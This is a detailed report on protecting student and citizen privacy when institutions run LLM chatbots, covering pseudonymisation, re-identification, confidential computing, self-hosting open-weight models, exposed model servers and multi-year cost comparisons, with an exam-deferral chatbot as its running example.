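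Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, tested this kind of removal on 384 prompts, each with five sensitive statements. They deleted one statement at a time and had a scoring model rate the new answer against the original. Deleting a health detail barely changed the score when the user wanted a concrete task done (+0.19 points), but lowered it by 5.78 points when the user wanted personal support. For concrete tasks, replacing the health detail with an invented one scored 14 points lower than deleting it, because the answer was based on an illness the user didn't have.

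The points have no fixed meaning, and the 384 prompts are spread thinly over 42 combinations of request and detail, but the pattern still fits the exam case. If the server deletes the diagnosis, a student who asks what proof she needs loses nothing, but one who writes that she is frightened of failing her degree may get a colder answer.

### Stand-ins that the server swaps back

In reversible pseudonymisation, the chatbot's server swaps "Ana Ruiz" for "PERSON_1" before sending a message to the provider, stores the pair in a local table, and restores the real name when the answer arrives. It must keep the same table for the whole conversation because every request repeats the earlier turns. Names and numbers are easier to replace than illnesses. For example, if a student writes "I'm Ana Ruiz. Dr Pons in Valencia suspects glandular fever. What proof do I need?", the server can replace "Ana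 Ruiz" more easily than "glandular fever".

| Method | What the provider receives | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Blanking out | I'm REMOVED. REMOVED in REMOVED suspects glandular fever. | The model can't tell the student from the doctor |
| Numbered placeholders | I'm PERSON_1. PERSON_2 in PLACE_1 suspects glandular fever. | Hides that the doctor is abroad |
| Realistic stand-ins | I'm Eva Soler. Dr Marín in Murcia suspects glandular fever. | Harder to swap back if the model shortens a name |
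| Broader true term | I'm PERSON_1. A doctor in Spain suspects an illness. | Still discloses that she is ill |
| False illness | I'm PERSON_1. A doctor in Spain suspects a broken wrist. | The answer may be wrong |

Realistic stand-ins keep the text natural to read, which is why *Million Tutoring Moves (MTM)* (2026), an open collection of tutoring sessions, uses them. They also hide the filter's mistakes, because a reader cannot easily tell a missed real name from the invented ones around it. With placeholders, a missed name stands out because it is the only name left in the text.

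Placeholders can usually be restored correctly in English text. Beskorovainyi had two models write 760 summaries and replies from filtered British documents, and his tool restored all but one of its placeholders in them. In Russian, where surname endings change with grammar, it restored only about 95% of name placeholders correctly. One of the models also produced placeholders that the tool had never issued, including 21 in English. The server should therefore check each answer for leftover placeholders before showing it, because a student might otherwise be told to contact "ORG_2".

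### What filtering costs in answer quality

Replacing sensitive details with consistent stand-ins generally preserves the usefulness of answers better than deleting them. *Say Something Else* (2026) tested seven leading models and found that answers kept 98.5% of their usefulness with stand-ins and 86.6% when the details were left out. Replacing details with vaguer ones did worse overall than sending the original text. Exam rules are probably an exception, because they already use broad terms such as "illness".

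Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, measured how anonymizing text with placeholders affected five older models on eleven benchmarks. Most scores fell by a few points, but GPT-4o mini's score fell from 0.80 to 0.32 on a benchmark that requires answering from supplied passages. This is worrying for retrieval chatbots, which also answer from supplied passages.

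This probably happened because the tool replaced places, products and sums of money as well as people. In one question about eclipses, it replaced both the Earth and the Sun. A university can avoid most of this by filtering only users' messages and private records, not its published rules. It also has to keep course names, or the model can't match a student's exam to the rule about it. Deußer and colleagues also found that telling the model about the placeholders made no real difference.

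### Why text without names is not anonymous

Suppose the filter has removed every name and number from the exam conversation, and about 3,000 of the university's 30,000 students have an exam that Thursday. If one in 50 of those 3,000 is staying with parents abroad, 60 remain. If one in five of the 60 holds a scholarship, 12 remain. If one in 20 students has been ill since Sunday, we would expect fewer than one student to match by chance. These proportions are invented and treat the facts as unrelated, but they show how a few ordinary details could identify her.

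The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney made the same point with census data in 2000. She calculated that postcode, sex and date of birth were enough to single out 87% of Americans. A later recalculation put the figure at 63%.

Even when the details in a conversation fit only one student, a reader needs other information to work out her name. A lecturer who saw the conversation in a leaked log might recognise her at once, but a reviewer at the provider has no class list. Removing names is therefore still worthwhile, because it keeps casual readers from identifying students and stops anyone from finding a particular person by searching a stolen file for their name.

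Models can also infer personal details that users never state. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave LLMs the comments of Reddit users and asked them to guess traits such as location, age and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Du and colleagues warn that attackers could use such guesses to identify people from their public posts. A few messages to an exams office contain much less information than a Reddit history, but their spelling and phrasing may still suggest the writer's first language.

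Beskorovainyi's leak rates count only literal values left in the text, and the other filter tests also measure whether software spots private details. None of them measures how many people a determined reader could still identify from the filtered text, so a university should not describe filtered chats as anonymous in its privacy notice.

A small model on the server could make it harder for the provider to link details about a student. It would rewrite each question so that it stands alone, for example "Which form does a student use to defer an exam through illness?", and the server would send no chat history. Suppose a student mentions a scholarship, parents abroad and an illness over five messages. If the server sent the full history each time, the fifth request would contain everything she had written. With rewriting, the fifth request contains only the fact that somebody is ill, and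 the other details go out in separate requests. The provider could still try to group the requests by time, which is harder when the chatbot is busy.

### Keeping sensitive questions in-house

If a question makes no sense without its sensitive part, the institution can avoid sending the question to the provider. A classifier on the institution's own server sorts incoming questions. It sends those about published rules to the provider, those about health, debt or harassment to a model on the institution's own machines, and a few to staff.

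Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions a day and 100 of them are sensitive. If the classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, 135 questions stay in-house and 10 sensitive ones still reach the provider. Staff would need more than 11 hours a day to answer all 135 at five minutes each. A local model therefore has to answer most of them, if it can do so well enough, and staff can handle the cases where a wrong answer would do harm, such as a student describing violence at home. Zhang and colleagues suggest similar human checks for their filter's doubtful cases.

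The classifier has to assess the whole conversation, not just the latest message. A student's question about her scholarship looks harmless, but if the server sends it to the provider with the usual history, the diagnosis she mentioned earlier goes too. Once a conversation has moved in-house, it should stay there unless the server removes the history before sending a message to the provider.

The two models can also share the work. Beskorovainyi mentions PAPILLON, a research system that divides a request between a local and an outside model to limit what leaks. In the exam case, the local model could ask the outside one how universities usually treat foreign doctors' notes, then apply the answer and the university's own rules to her situation. The provider would receive only the general question.

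### Confidential computing

The other measures change the text or keep it at home. Confidential computing sends it whole but restricts who can read it while the model runs. Ordinary encryption ends at that point, and an administrator of the machine could copy the text from memory. Some recent processors and graphics cards can set aside memory that other software on the machine, including the operator's own, cannot read. A request then goes through these steps:

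1. The host loads the model and the software that runs it into the protected memory.
2. The chip computes a checksum of that software and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The university's server compares the checksum with that of a version which someone it trusts has inspected, and sends nothing if they differ.
4. The server encrypts the request so that only the software in the protected memory can decrypt it.
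5. That software runs the model and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

Steps 2 and 3 are called remote attestation. A customer who skips them must trust the host's claim that the protection is on. Attestation shows which software is running, but someone still has to read the code to confirm that it doesn't log prompts.

Protected memory doesn't help if the software inside it has a flaw. In the NEAR AI break-in, the intruder could have watched requests in the confidential mode as well as ordinary ones. Protected memory is also vulnerable to physical access. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Both companies regard such physical attacks as outside what their protection covers. Because the host has physical access to its machines, the technology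 protects better against curious employees and remote intruders than against a host determined to read the text.

With confidential computing, the server doesn't have to remove anything from the exam conversation. The model receives the diagnosis, the foreign note and the scholarship, and answers as well as it would without any protection. ZDR limits what remains after the answer, while confidential computing also protects the data while the model is processing it. The choice of models may be narrower, because a company that keeps its model secret has to offer confidential computing itself, whereas any suitably equipped host can run an open-weight model.

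A university that buys a finished chatbot should ask which machine performs the encryption in step 4. If the vendor's server does, the vendor can read every message before it is encrypted.

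## Running an open-weight model in-house

Confidential computing stops the host from reading a request, but the request still goes to the host. An institution can avoid this by self-hosting, which means downloading an open-weight model and running it on machines the institution controls. None of the exam-deferral conversation then reaches a model provider. But the university takes over the provider's work, including buying graphics cards and deciding how long to keep the logs.

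*Towards Democratized Academic LLM Hosting* (Ahmed, Deb and colleagues, 2026) describes how Dutch universities run models in-house, based on a workshop in Delft with more than 80 participants. Participants reported from experience that many useful services needed only modest hardware, but that many institutions lacked the capacity to run one reliably. These reports are not survey results.

### Choosing a model and reading its licence

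A model's name often gives its size in billions of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. *GWDG Chat AI* (May 2026), a University of Bremen guide, recommends Qwen 3.6 35B A3B for everyday writing and also lists Llama 3.3 70B and GPT OSS 120B. "A3B" means the Qwen model uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. It needs as much memory as other models of its size but generates text much faster than most of them.

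Open-weight models come with different licences. OpenAI released GPT OSS under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use. Cohere allows only non-commercial use of its Command R7B, so a university might be able to run it where a chatbot vendor could not. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 does not let people and companies based in the EU use the versions that can read images, though they can use the text-only versions. A university in the EU that wants students to upload photos of doctor's notes would need to check the licence first.

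A downloaded model stays the same until the institution replaces it. API providers can withdraw a model mid-project, and Ahmed and colleagues note that researchers may then have to repeat their experiments. But self-hosted models also become outdated. JGU Mainz, a German university, plans to change its models once per semester, during the break, and advises researchers not to start long experiments on models it is about to retire. Before each change, an institution should run its chatbot's test questions on the new model, because the same instructions may produce different answers.

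### How much memory a model needs

A model runs quickly only if it fits into the memory of one or more graphics cards. The amount it needs is roughly:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8, plus working memory

Developers usually publish models at 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 8 or 4 bits, called quantisation, saves memory but can make answers worse.

| Model size | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
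|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 6 GB | 3 GB | 1.5 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 35 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 70 GB | 35 GB |

Working memory holds a set of numbers for every token the model has read or written, the same numbers that providers keep in a prompt cache. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers and store 2,048 numbers per token in each, or about 164,000 per token. At 16 bits each, these take up a third of a megabyte. The last request in the exam conversation has 4,300 tokens and the answer adds 300, which together need about 1.5 GB. Serving ten such requests at the same time would need about 15 GB.

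In *Chat AI*, Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues (2024) fitted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 8 bits onto two Nvidia H100 cards with 80 GB each. They could fit it onto one card only by greatly reducing the amount of text it could hold. This is because the model leaves about 10 GB free on one card, enough for at most six exam requests. Two cards leave 90 GB, enough for about 60.

### Sizing for the busiest hour

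Suppose the exam chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a day with five questions each, or 5,000 requests. If a fifth of them arrive in one hour, the model has to generate 1,000 answers. At 300 tokens each, that is 300,000 tokens in the hour, or about 83 tokens a second.

The model also has to process the input, which averages 3,500 tokens per request, or almost 1,000 tokens a second in that hour. Models process input much faster than they generate output because they can handle many tokens of a request at once. Prompt caching reduces the amount of input they have to process.

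At 30 tokens a second, an answer takes ten seconds to write, so about three would be in progress at any moment if students spread their questions evenly. But if the exams office emails everyone at noon and 500 questions arrive within five minutes, the model has to write 500 tokens a second, six times the hourly average. The institution can buy enough hardware for such peaks or tell students they may have to wait.

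Doosthosseini and colleagues measured how many short answers their system could produce by asking each model to count from one to ten, which takes about 30 tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters answered 27 requests a second (roughly 800 tokens), while models with 70 and 72 billion answered two (roughly 60 tokens). On that evidence, the small model could easily handle the exam chatbot, and the large ones would be too slow. But the test dates from 2024, and newer designs that use only some of their parameters for each token generate text much faster. An institution should run its own test with requests as long as those its chatbot sends.

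### The software around the model

A serving program loads the model, accepts requests and returns answers. Ollama is easy to install and suits small groups, while vLLM handles many simultaneous requests more efficiently. Both can offer an OpenAI-compatible API, so developers can often move an existing chatbot to a local model by changing the API address and key.

Nebula, at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam (VU), for example, runs several open-weight models on two graphics cards with Ollama, and has handled up to about 35 simultaneous users. A chat interface, Open WebUI, sits in front of the models, and a self-hosted LiteLLM gateway sends each request to the right model. The gateway counts tokens and active users but, by design, doesn't log conversations. It can also forward requests to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so users can't tell from the name Nebula alone where their text goes. Attackers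 compromised LiteLLM in March, so the gateway also needs the version checks described earlier.

The retrieval system has to move in-house too, including the program that converts questions for the search. Extracting text from the institution's documents is another weak point. In one case from the Dutch workshop, Open WebUI's standard tool extracted only a document's headings. If exam regulations were indexed this way, the chatbot could not retrieve the rules themselves, and users might notice only that its answers were vague.

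Access control starts with a login or, for a public chatbot, limits on how many requests one visitor can send. Blablador, a model service run by the German research centre Jülich, introduced such limits after more users connected AI agents, which send many requests in quick succession. If a council sets no limits, one visitor's program could slow the chatbot down for everyone.

### A 3-billion-parameter model on exam-deferral questions

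*Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes JAMN Bot, a chatbot built at MacEwan University in Canada that is almost exactly the one in the running example. It is part of a prototype app for requesting exam deferrals and runs Llama 3.2 3B at about 4 bits per parameter through Ollama. Its knowledge base has only ten passages, loosely based on the university's policy. For each question, the server adds the six closest passages to the prompt.

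The researchers wrote 43 questions with model answers, and three of the researchers scored the bot's replies from 0 to 2. The bot averaged 1.63 for groundedness (whether the answer follows from the documents) and 1.24 for correctness, which is closer to partly right than to fully right. On questions about the deferral rules, it scored a perfect 2 for groundedness but only 1.37 for correctness. A chatbot can therefore base its answer on the right documents and still give a student an incomplete or wrong answer. The bot did worst on questions about scheduling, with 0.87 for groundedness and 0.73 for correctness.

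Seven models then received the same questions and passages, and GPT-5.4 scored their answers. Each score is the average of groundedness and correctness. The two closed models in the table are GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.5.

| Model | Deferral rules | Hostile or off-topic questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 1.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.00 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| Opus 4.5 | 1.97 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
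| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.79 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.97 | 1.17 | 1.60 |
| Command R7B | 1.72 | 1.42 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.54 | 0.84 | 1.17 |

Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as the two closed models, although the best open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by some months. The top three scores differ by less than 0.08, which is how much one model's scores varied between runs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much larger model than Llama, scored lower because it tended to add material that was not in the passages. When the server supplies the right passage, following instructions seems to matter more than general ability.

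The 3B model almost matched the best models on the deferral rules but fell well behind on hostile or off-topic questions. That gap is a serious weakness for a public chatbot, because residents can ask about things the documents don't cover.

JAMN Bot has three safeguards for such questions. A pattern filter blocks hostile messages before the search, a similarity threshold discards irrelevant passages, and a standard refusal replaces the answer if no passage is left. The filter caught all four openly hostile prompts. The threshold discarded nothing, because even the least similar passage scored 0.505 and the cut-off was 0.3. Every question that got past the filter reached the model with six passages attached, relevant or not. An institution should set its own threshold by testing questions it wants the chatbot to refuse, rather than copy one from another system.

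Part of the problem was the search, which ranked a correct passage first for 67% of the 36 answerable questions and among the top three for 89%. In two cases it missed the privacy policy that covered the student's request, so even a much better model would not have received the rule.

Farinas and colleagues also compared the 4-bit version with a 16-bit version on an outside host. Human raters scored the 16-bit version higher for correctness (1.43 against 1.24), and its answers were better on 20 questions and worse on eight. The two setups also differed in host and code, so quantisation may not be the only cause. But a 3-billion-parameter model needs only 6 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary graphics card, so a university would gain little by shrinking it.

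GPT-5.4 gave the 4-bit version 1.44 for correctness, well above the 1.24 that human markers gave it. A university that lets an AI system mark its tests could therefore overrate the cheap model it hopes to use, so staff who know the rules should mark at least some of the answers.

JAMN Bot took just under a minute per answer, and no students have used it in a live service. Railway, a commercial cloud company, hosted it, so the text still went to an outside company, though not one that makes models.

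### The UK Department for Business and Trade

The British department also self-hosts on another company's machines. *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* (Lambert, 2025) describes how it runs open-weight models for its own analysts in a private section of Amazon's cloud, cut off from the public internet. Staff use the models to extract data from long documents, sort responses to policy consultations and analyse trade agreements. Some teams had previously run open-source models without graphics cards, which limited them to weaker models.

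The first trial had 15 users. Lambert, a data scientist in the department, reports no critical problems and positive feedback, but gives no figures on accuracy or speed. She names cost as one of the biggest challenges, which the department addresses mainly by sharing models between projects.

The department chooses the model, controls the logs and decides who can use the system, and no model company receives its text. Amazon still owns the hardware, so a US warrant might cover anything stored on it. The trial involved 15 analysts with known accounts, whose demands are very different from those of thousands of anonymous residents, so it is weak evidence of whether a department could run a public chatbot this way.

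### Chat AI in Germany

The GWDG, a computing centre that serves the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, runs the largest of these services, Chat AI, which it opened in February 2024 on supercomputers built for research. *Souveräne KI-(Grund)versorgung in Deutschland* (Kunkel, 2025) reports that by September 2025 the GWDG's AI services had more than 700,000 users from over 400 institutions, who each sent about one request a day on average.

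Research supercomputers run long jobs from a queue, but chat users expect answers within seconds. A program therefore keeps the models ready in running jobs and starts more copies when demand rises. A web server takes the user's login and message and passes the message to the supercomputer through a connection that can start only one fixed script. An attacker who took over the web server could read conversations as they passed through, but would find it hard to reach the research data on the supercomputer. Doosthosseini and colleagues report that these extra layers add a delay of about 23 milliseconds.

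The service doesn't store prompts or answers on its servers. The conversation history stays in the user's browser, and the GWDG records only the account, time and model for each request, to monitor load and spot misuse. The University of Jena's local chat service, by contrast, keeps chats on university servers so that users can resume them, according to the university's *OpenWebUI prompt*. This probably makes it easier for Jena's users to switch devices, but the university has to protect the stored conversations.

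Chat AI's privacy promise has exceptions that a user could easily miss:

- **Document collections.** GWDG's *Chat AI*, the service's documentation, explains that documents users upload for repeated searching stay on the server. In a March 2026 talk, Safenreider (2026), in *KI Services*, described this store as encrypted and opened with a key that the user holds.
- **Web search.** If a user switches it on, the system draws on the entire chat history to write a query for a search engine. A student who has mentioned glandular fever could find it in that query.
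- **Outside models.** Chat AI also offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic, marked "External". TUHH's *Fact sheet*, which Hamburg University of Technology wrote for its users, warns that requests to the OpenAI models go to Microsoft's servers in Europe, including any personal information in them.

The early service had outages. Computers with graphics cards failed, the connection between the two systems broke, and large models took up to ten minutes to load, so extra copies might not be ready in time for a surge in demand. The GWDG also built a version on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing server software. According to *Interactive and Urgent HPC* (2026), the GWDG kept its own design because it has less overhead and depends on fewer outside components. However, the GWDG has to fix more bugs itself, while Kubernetes users can rely on a large community to fix them.

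Funding for the service has been less stable than one might expect from its user numbers. GWDG's *Additional Information regarding Academic Cloud* (2025), published in December, told universities that funding for the AI services was secure until June 2026, while GWDG's talks before and after gave December 2027 as the end of the project that pays for them. The service has continued. GWDG's *Academic Cloud to Be Available at All Higher Education Institutions in Schleswig-Holstein* (2026) announced in July that all nine public institutions in that state would use Chat AI, but only "until at least the end of the year". A university that builds its exam chatbot on a shared service should be able to move it elsewhere.

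### Albert and the French state's assistant

France's shared service, Albert API, is for developers in government. Run by the state's digital directorate, DINUM, it gives public bodies' software access to open-weight models through an interface that largely follows OpenAI's. Albert API's *Introduction* says the service can generate text, convert text for retrieval, recognise speech, read scanned documents and search indexed collections. A ministry can therefore build a retrieval chatbot on it without owning a graphics card or sending questions to a commercial provider at any step.

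The state also built a chat website for its officials, Albert Conversation, on top of Open WebUI. The French government's code catalogue lists the project (Etalab, *albert-conversation*) as archived, with the last change in April 2026. Meanwhile, under an agreement with the French company Mistral, DINUM (2025) tested a different assistant that used Mistral's proprietary models on dedicated servers run with Outscale, a French cloud company, under the SecNumCloud certificate. The state rents this service within the country and can't download the models to run them elsewhere.

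The trial gave 10,000 officials access to the assistant from December 2025 to June 2026. DITP's evaluation, *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), reports that 75% of the testers surveyed in the finance and justice ministries found the assistant useful for their work, and 56% used foreign tools such as ChatGPT less often because of it. But 57% thought other AI tools met their needs better. Most respondents were senior staff who had already used AI, so they could compare the assistant with other tools but don't represent all officials.

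The result matters for privacy because staff who find the official tool weaker may go back to personal accounts on services such as ChatGPT, and an in-house model doesn't protect what they type there. The French trial reduced the use of personal accounts but didn't end it. Ahmed and colleagues report that the network at one Dutch institution recorded about 3.5 million requests a month to commercial AI companies.

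*Le déploiement de l'intelligence artificielle dans les administrations publiques* (Letier, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) found that several French ministries had duplicated one another's work by each developing a general-purpose assistant. The report, written by government inspectors, recommends that administrations share graphics cards and hosting, and warns that costs often exceed forecasts. It also found that 73% of municipalities with fewer than 3,500 residents have no AI project. Such towns are very unlikely to run a model by themselves.

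### What the institution takes on

When an institution hosts the model itself, no outside provider holds a copy of the text, the text is not transferred to another country, and the institution does not have to rely on a provider's retention terms. It still has all the duties of a controller under the GDPR.

A university that runs the model itself is also responsible for the logs. The serving program or web server may write parts of each request to a file that nobody remembers to delete. The university should set a deletion date for every log before launch, then check what the software writes. Freedom of information requests will also cover those files.

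Abuse monitoring also stops unless the institution does it. If a visitor tries to use the council's model to write phishing emails, no provider will notice. Logs linking each person to each prompt would help to catch this and explain wrong answers, but they would also recreate the store of sensitive text that the council wanted to avoid. Ahmed and colleagues describe this conflict but don't resolve it. The GWDG's compromise of keeping accounts and times without the text is a sensible starting point. Ahmed and colleagues also found it unclear who would be liable if a self-hosted model helped somebody do harm, since the developer, the operator and the user could all be involved.

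Somebody has to be available when the service breaks. Blablador was largely the work of one person at first, and the team later grew to four. A chatbot that depends on one employee may stop working during that person's holiday, or go without a security fix.

### Exposed and vulnerable model servers

Many people who run their own models leave them open to strangers. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 computers in 130 countries with an Ollama service that anyone on the internet could reach. Some were on home connections, so the figure doesn't show how many belonged to institutions. In a smaller search in September 2025, Cisco's security researchers found more than 1,100 such servers, about a fifth of which had models ready for use.

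Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Administrators open it to the network so that the chatbot's web server can reach it, but Ollama itself doesn't require a password. A stranger who finds the open port can use the graphics card or delete the models. This access can slow or alter the chatbot, though it doesn't by itself expose past conversations.

Flaws in the serving programs can be worse. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that several of them, including vLLM and SGLang, shared unsafe code that projects had copied from one another. An attacker who could reach the right network port could run their own programs on the server. The NEAR AI break-in also began with a flaw in SGLang.

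The basic defences are inexpensive:

1. Put the model server on an internal network where only the chatbot's own server can reach it, and require a key even there.
2. Give the model server no route to the internet, and bring in updates through a separate machine.
3. Download models only in the safetensors format, which holds only data. Some older formats can run hidden code when the server loads them.
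4. Subscribe to the serving program's security announcements, and name two people who can install an urgent fix.
5. Scan the institution's own internet addresses regularly for open model servers, including any that a department set up without telling the IT office.

The last step matters especially at universities, because Ahmed and colleagues found that teachers and researchers often run AI tools without the institution's knowledge. These measures protect the server, but planted instructions and missing permission checks must be handled in the chatbot itself.

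### Sharing a service or renting a server

An institution can avoid the large model companies without buying any hardware. The options differ mainly in who operates the machines.

| Arrangement | Who could read the text | Who patches the model software | Could a US warrant reach it through the host? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institution's own machines | The institution's administrators | The institution | No, as there is no outside host |
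| Shared public service in the same country | The service's administrators | The service | Unlikely |
| Rented server from a domestic host | The institution, and the host if it inspects the machine | The institution | Only if the host is subject to US jurisdiction |
| Rented section of an American company's cloud | The institution, and possibly the cloud company | The institution, unless it uses a managed service | Yes, for stored text |

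Sharing makes better use of expensive graphics cards. Kunkel plans 20 cards for every 50,000 users, four for small models and 16 for two large ones. If each user sends ten requests a day, as he expects in future, each card would handle an average of 25,000 a day. The exam chatbot's 5,000 daily requests would use a fifth of one card's capacity. On its own, the university would have to buy at least one card and preferably a spare, and both would sit idle at night. Kunkel lists a separate service at every university among the arrangements that look unsustainable. He works for the centre that would benefit from a shared service, but these figures support his view for small chatbots.

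A shared service is still an outside organisation, so the university needs a processor contract with it. The university should ask the same questions it would ask a commercial provider, including whether the service logs prompts and whether any model on its list runs elsewhere. The university also has to accept the service's limits and its schedule for retiring models.

Availability varies widely by country and sector. In a March 2026 presentation, GÉANT (2026), the association of European research networks, counted 15 national networks that offered AI services, including Norway's chat service for students and staff. The count includes services such as AI-managed Wi-Fi, so fewer than 15 may offer a language model. In the United States, Purdue University's Anvil supercomputer gives researchers access to open-weight models through a national programme (*AI-VERDE*, 2025). Schools and small councils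 often have no equivalent and may have to form a group with neighbours or ask a regional IT association to run a shared model.

Renting a server from a domestic company suits an institution with technical staff but no adequate server room. The institution installs the model itself and can move the model files to another host, which it couldn't do with a proprietary model like those in the French trial. A benefits or immigration service should look for a host that offers confidential computing.

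## What each arrangement costs over several years

An API bill rises with every question students ask, while a server costs about the same whether they use it or not and needs someone to maintain it. Most of the cost comparison follows from this difference. All amounts below are in US dollars.

### The API bill

Providers charge one price for the text a model reads (input) and a higher one, often five times as much, for the text it writes (output):

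cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

The exam-deferral conversation uses 17,500 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. At 1,000 conversations every day of the year, the university would use about 6.39 billion input tokens and 0.55 billion output tokens. At $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, it would pay about $9,100 a year. At $10 and $50, it would pay about $91,000.

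Current prices are lower at both ends of the range. The table uses Anthropic's *Pricing*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and an OpenAI rate card that lists its small model, GPT-6 Luna. The price of GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model on an outside host, comes from *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a research paper with prices from October.

| Model | Input price | Output price | One conversation | One year |
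|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.25 cents | $913 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | $0.15 | $0.50 | 0.34 cents | $1,232 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 5 cents | $18,250 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | 20 cents | $73,000 |

The leading models cost 80 times as much as the small ones. That is hard to justify for questions about published rules, because Llama 3.3 70B answered them about as well as two closed models in the JAMN Bot tests.

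Input makes up 70% of the bill in the first, third and fourth rows, so halving the retrieved text from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens would cut those bills by a fifth. It would also reduce the amount of text sent to the provider.

### What changes the bill

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) explains in its cost method that providers bill this reasoning as output. If a leading model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each 300-token answer, the bill doubles from $73,000 to $146,000.

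According to Anthropic, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards split the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier models do. A budget based on an older model's token counts could therefore be almost a quarter too low, even if the price per token stays the same.

**Caching.** Providers charge less for the start of a prompt if the model has processed the same text recently. Anthropic charges 10% of the normal input price on most models and 2.5% on Fable 5.2, but it charges 25% more than the normal price to store the text for five minutes. The exam chatbot sends the same 600 tokens of instructions 1.8 million times a year. Reading them from the cache would save about $8,500 a year on Fable 5.2 and $100 on Haiku 5.5. But these instructions may be too short, because providers have usually cached only text of about 1,000 tokens or more.

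With discounts this large, the university might not need retrieval. Suppose its exam regulations run to 20,000 tokens. On Fable 5.2, reading all of them from the cache costs 0.4 cents per request, while 2,000 tokens of newly retrieved passages cost 1.6 cents. Sending all the regulations with each request would reduce the yearly bill from $73,000 to about $43,000, not counting the cost of refilling the cache after quiet periods. On Haiku 5.5, the two methods cost the same. Sending all the regulations would also remove the risk of a search missing the right rule, and the cached text would contain no student's personal data.

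OpenAI adds 10% for regional processing on models released since 5 March 2026. This comes to $91 a year for the small model and $7,300 for the leading one. Anthropic adds the same 10% on its newer models to keep processing in the United States.

OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches of an index it hosts. One such search per question would cost about $4,600 a year, five times the small model's token cost. One web search per question, at $10 per 1,000, would cost $18,250 a year. Running the document search on the university's own machines avoids the $2.50 charge and keeps the documents off OpenAI's servers.

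If the number of conversations grows by 30% a year, the five-year bill is nine times the first year's, compared with five times if use stays flat. Longer conversations also raise the bill, since a ten-question conversation costs 2.4 times as much as a five-question one.

### What a server costs

For a self-hosted model, the yearly cost is:

hardware price ÷ years of use + power + hosting + staff time

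The first term covers replacement if the institution sets that amount aside each year. Suppose the university buys a server with two RTX 5090 graphics cards, the second partly as a spare. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (Knoop and Holtmann, 2026) gives prices of about $2,000 per card and about $0.27 per kilowatt-hour for electricity for European businesses. The other figures in the table are illustrative.

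| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $10,000 server, replaced after five years | $2,000 |
| Power | 400 watts on average, day and night | $950 |
| Hosting | Space, network and backups | $1,000 |
| Staff | One day a week of a post that costs $80,000 a year | $16,000 |
| Total | | $19,950 |

Staff time is 80% of the total. The table includes only the extra work of running the model, such as installing security fixes and restarting the server when it fails. It leaves out updating the exam rules and reading complaints, which someone must do under any arrangement.

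The break-even volume is the server's yearly cost divided by the API's price per conversation:

| API model for comparison | Break-even, all costs | Break-even without staff |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21,900 conversations a day | 4,300 a day |
| Middle | 1,090 a day | 216 a day |
| Leading | 273 a day | 54 a day |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the server would also run a small model. The exam chatbot, with 1,000 conversations a day, is far below the figure in that row. A supplier can make almost any server look like good value by comparing the cost of a small model on its own hardware with the price of a leading API model.

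Even the first row probably understates the cost of the server. At 21,900 conversations a day, the model would have to generate about 1,800 tokens a second in the busiest hour. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) assumes 150 to 200 tokens a second for one RTX 5090 running models of 24 to 32 billion parameters. Smaller models are faster, but the university would probably need more cards, which would raise the break-even point again.

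A server costs less to run at an institution that already runs graphics cards for research. If the chatbot adds only two hours of work a week, at about $50 an hour, the server costs about $9,000 a year and breaks even at roughly 9,800 conversations a day.

### Paying for an idle card

An institution that rents cards by the hour avoids buying them but still pays for idle time, because it has to rent enough cards to run at least one copy of the model, however few questions arrive. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) calculates the number of cards to rent by multiplying the number that one copy needs by the number of copies needed to meet demand. The paper is about security operations, but the calculation works for any chatbot.

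| Hourly price of one card | One card for a full year |
|---|---|
| $0.90, a research group's local cluster | $7,900 |
| $2.49, an H100 at a spot price in March 2026 | $21,800 |
| $3.48, a rental marketplace in May 2026 | $30,500 |
| $6.98, an H100 on Microsoft's Azure | $61,100 |

The first and third prices come from *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026), which doesn't specify the type of card. The second comes from *The Embedder's Dilemma*. Hosts can usually take back a machine rented at a spot price, so spot rental is a poor choice for a public service.

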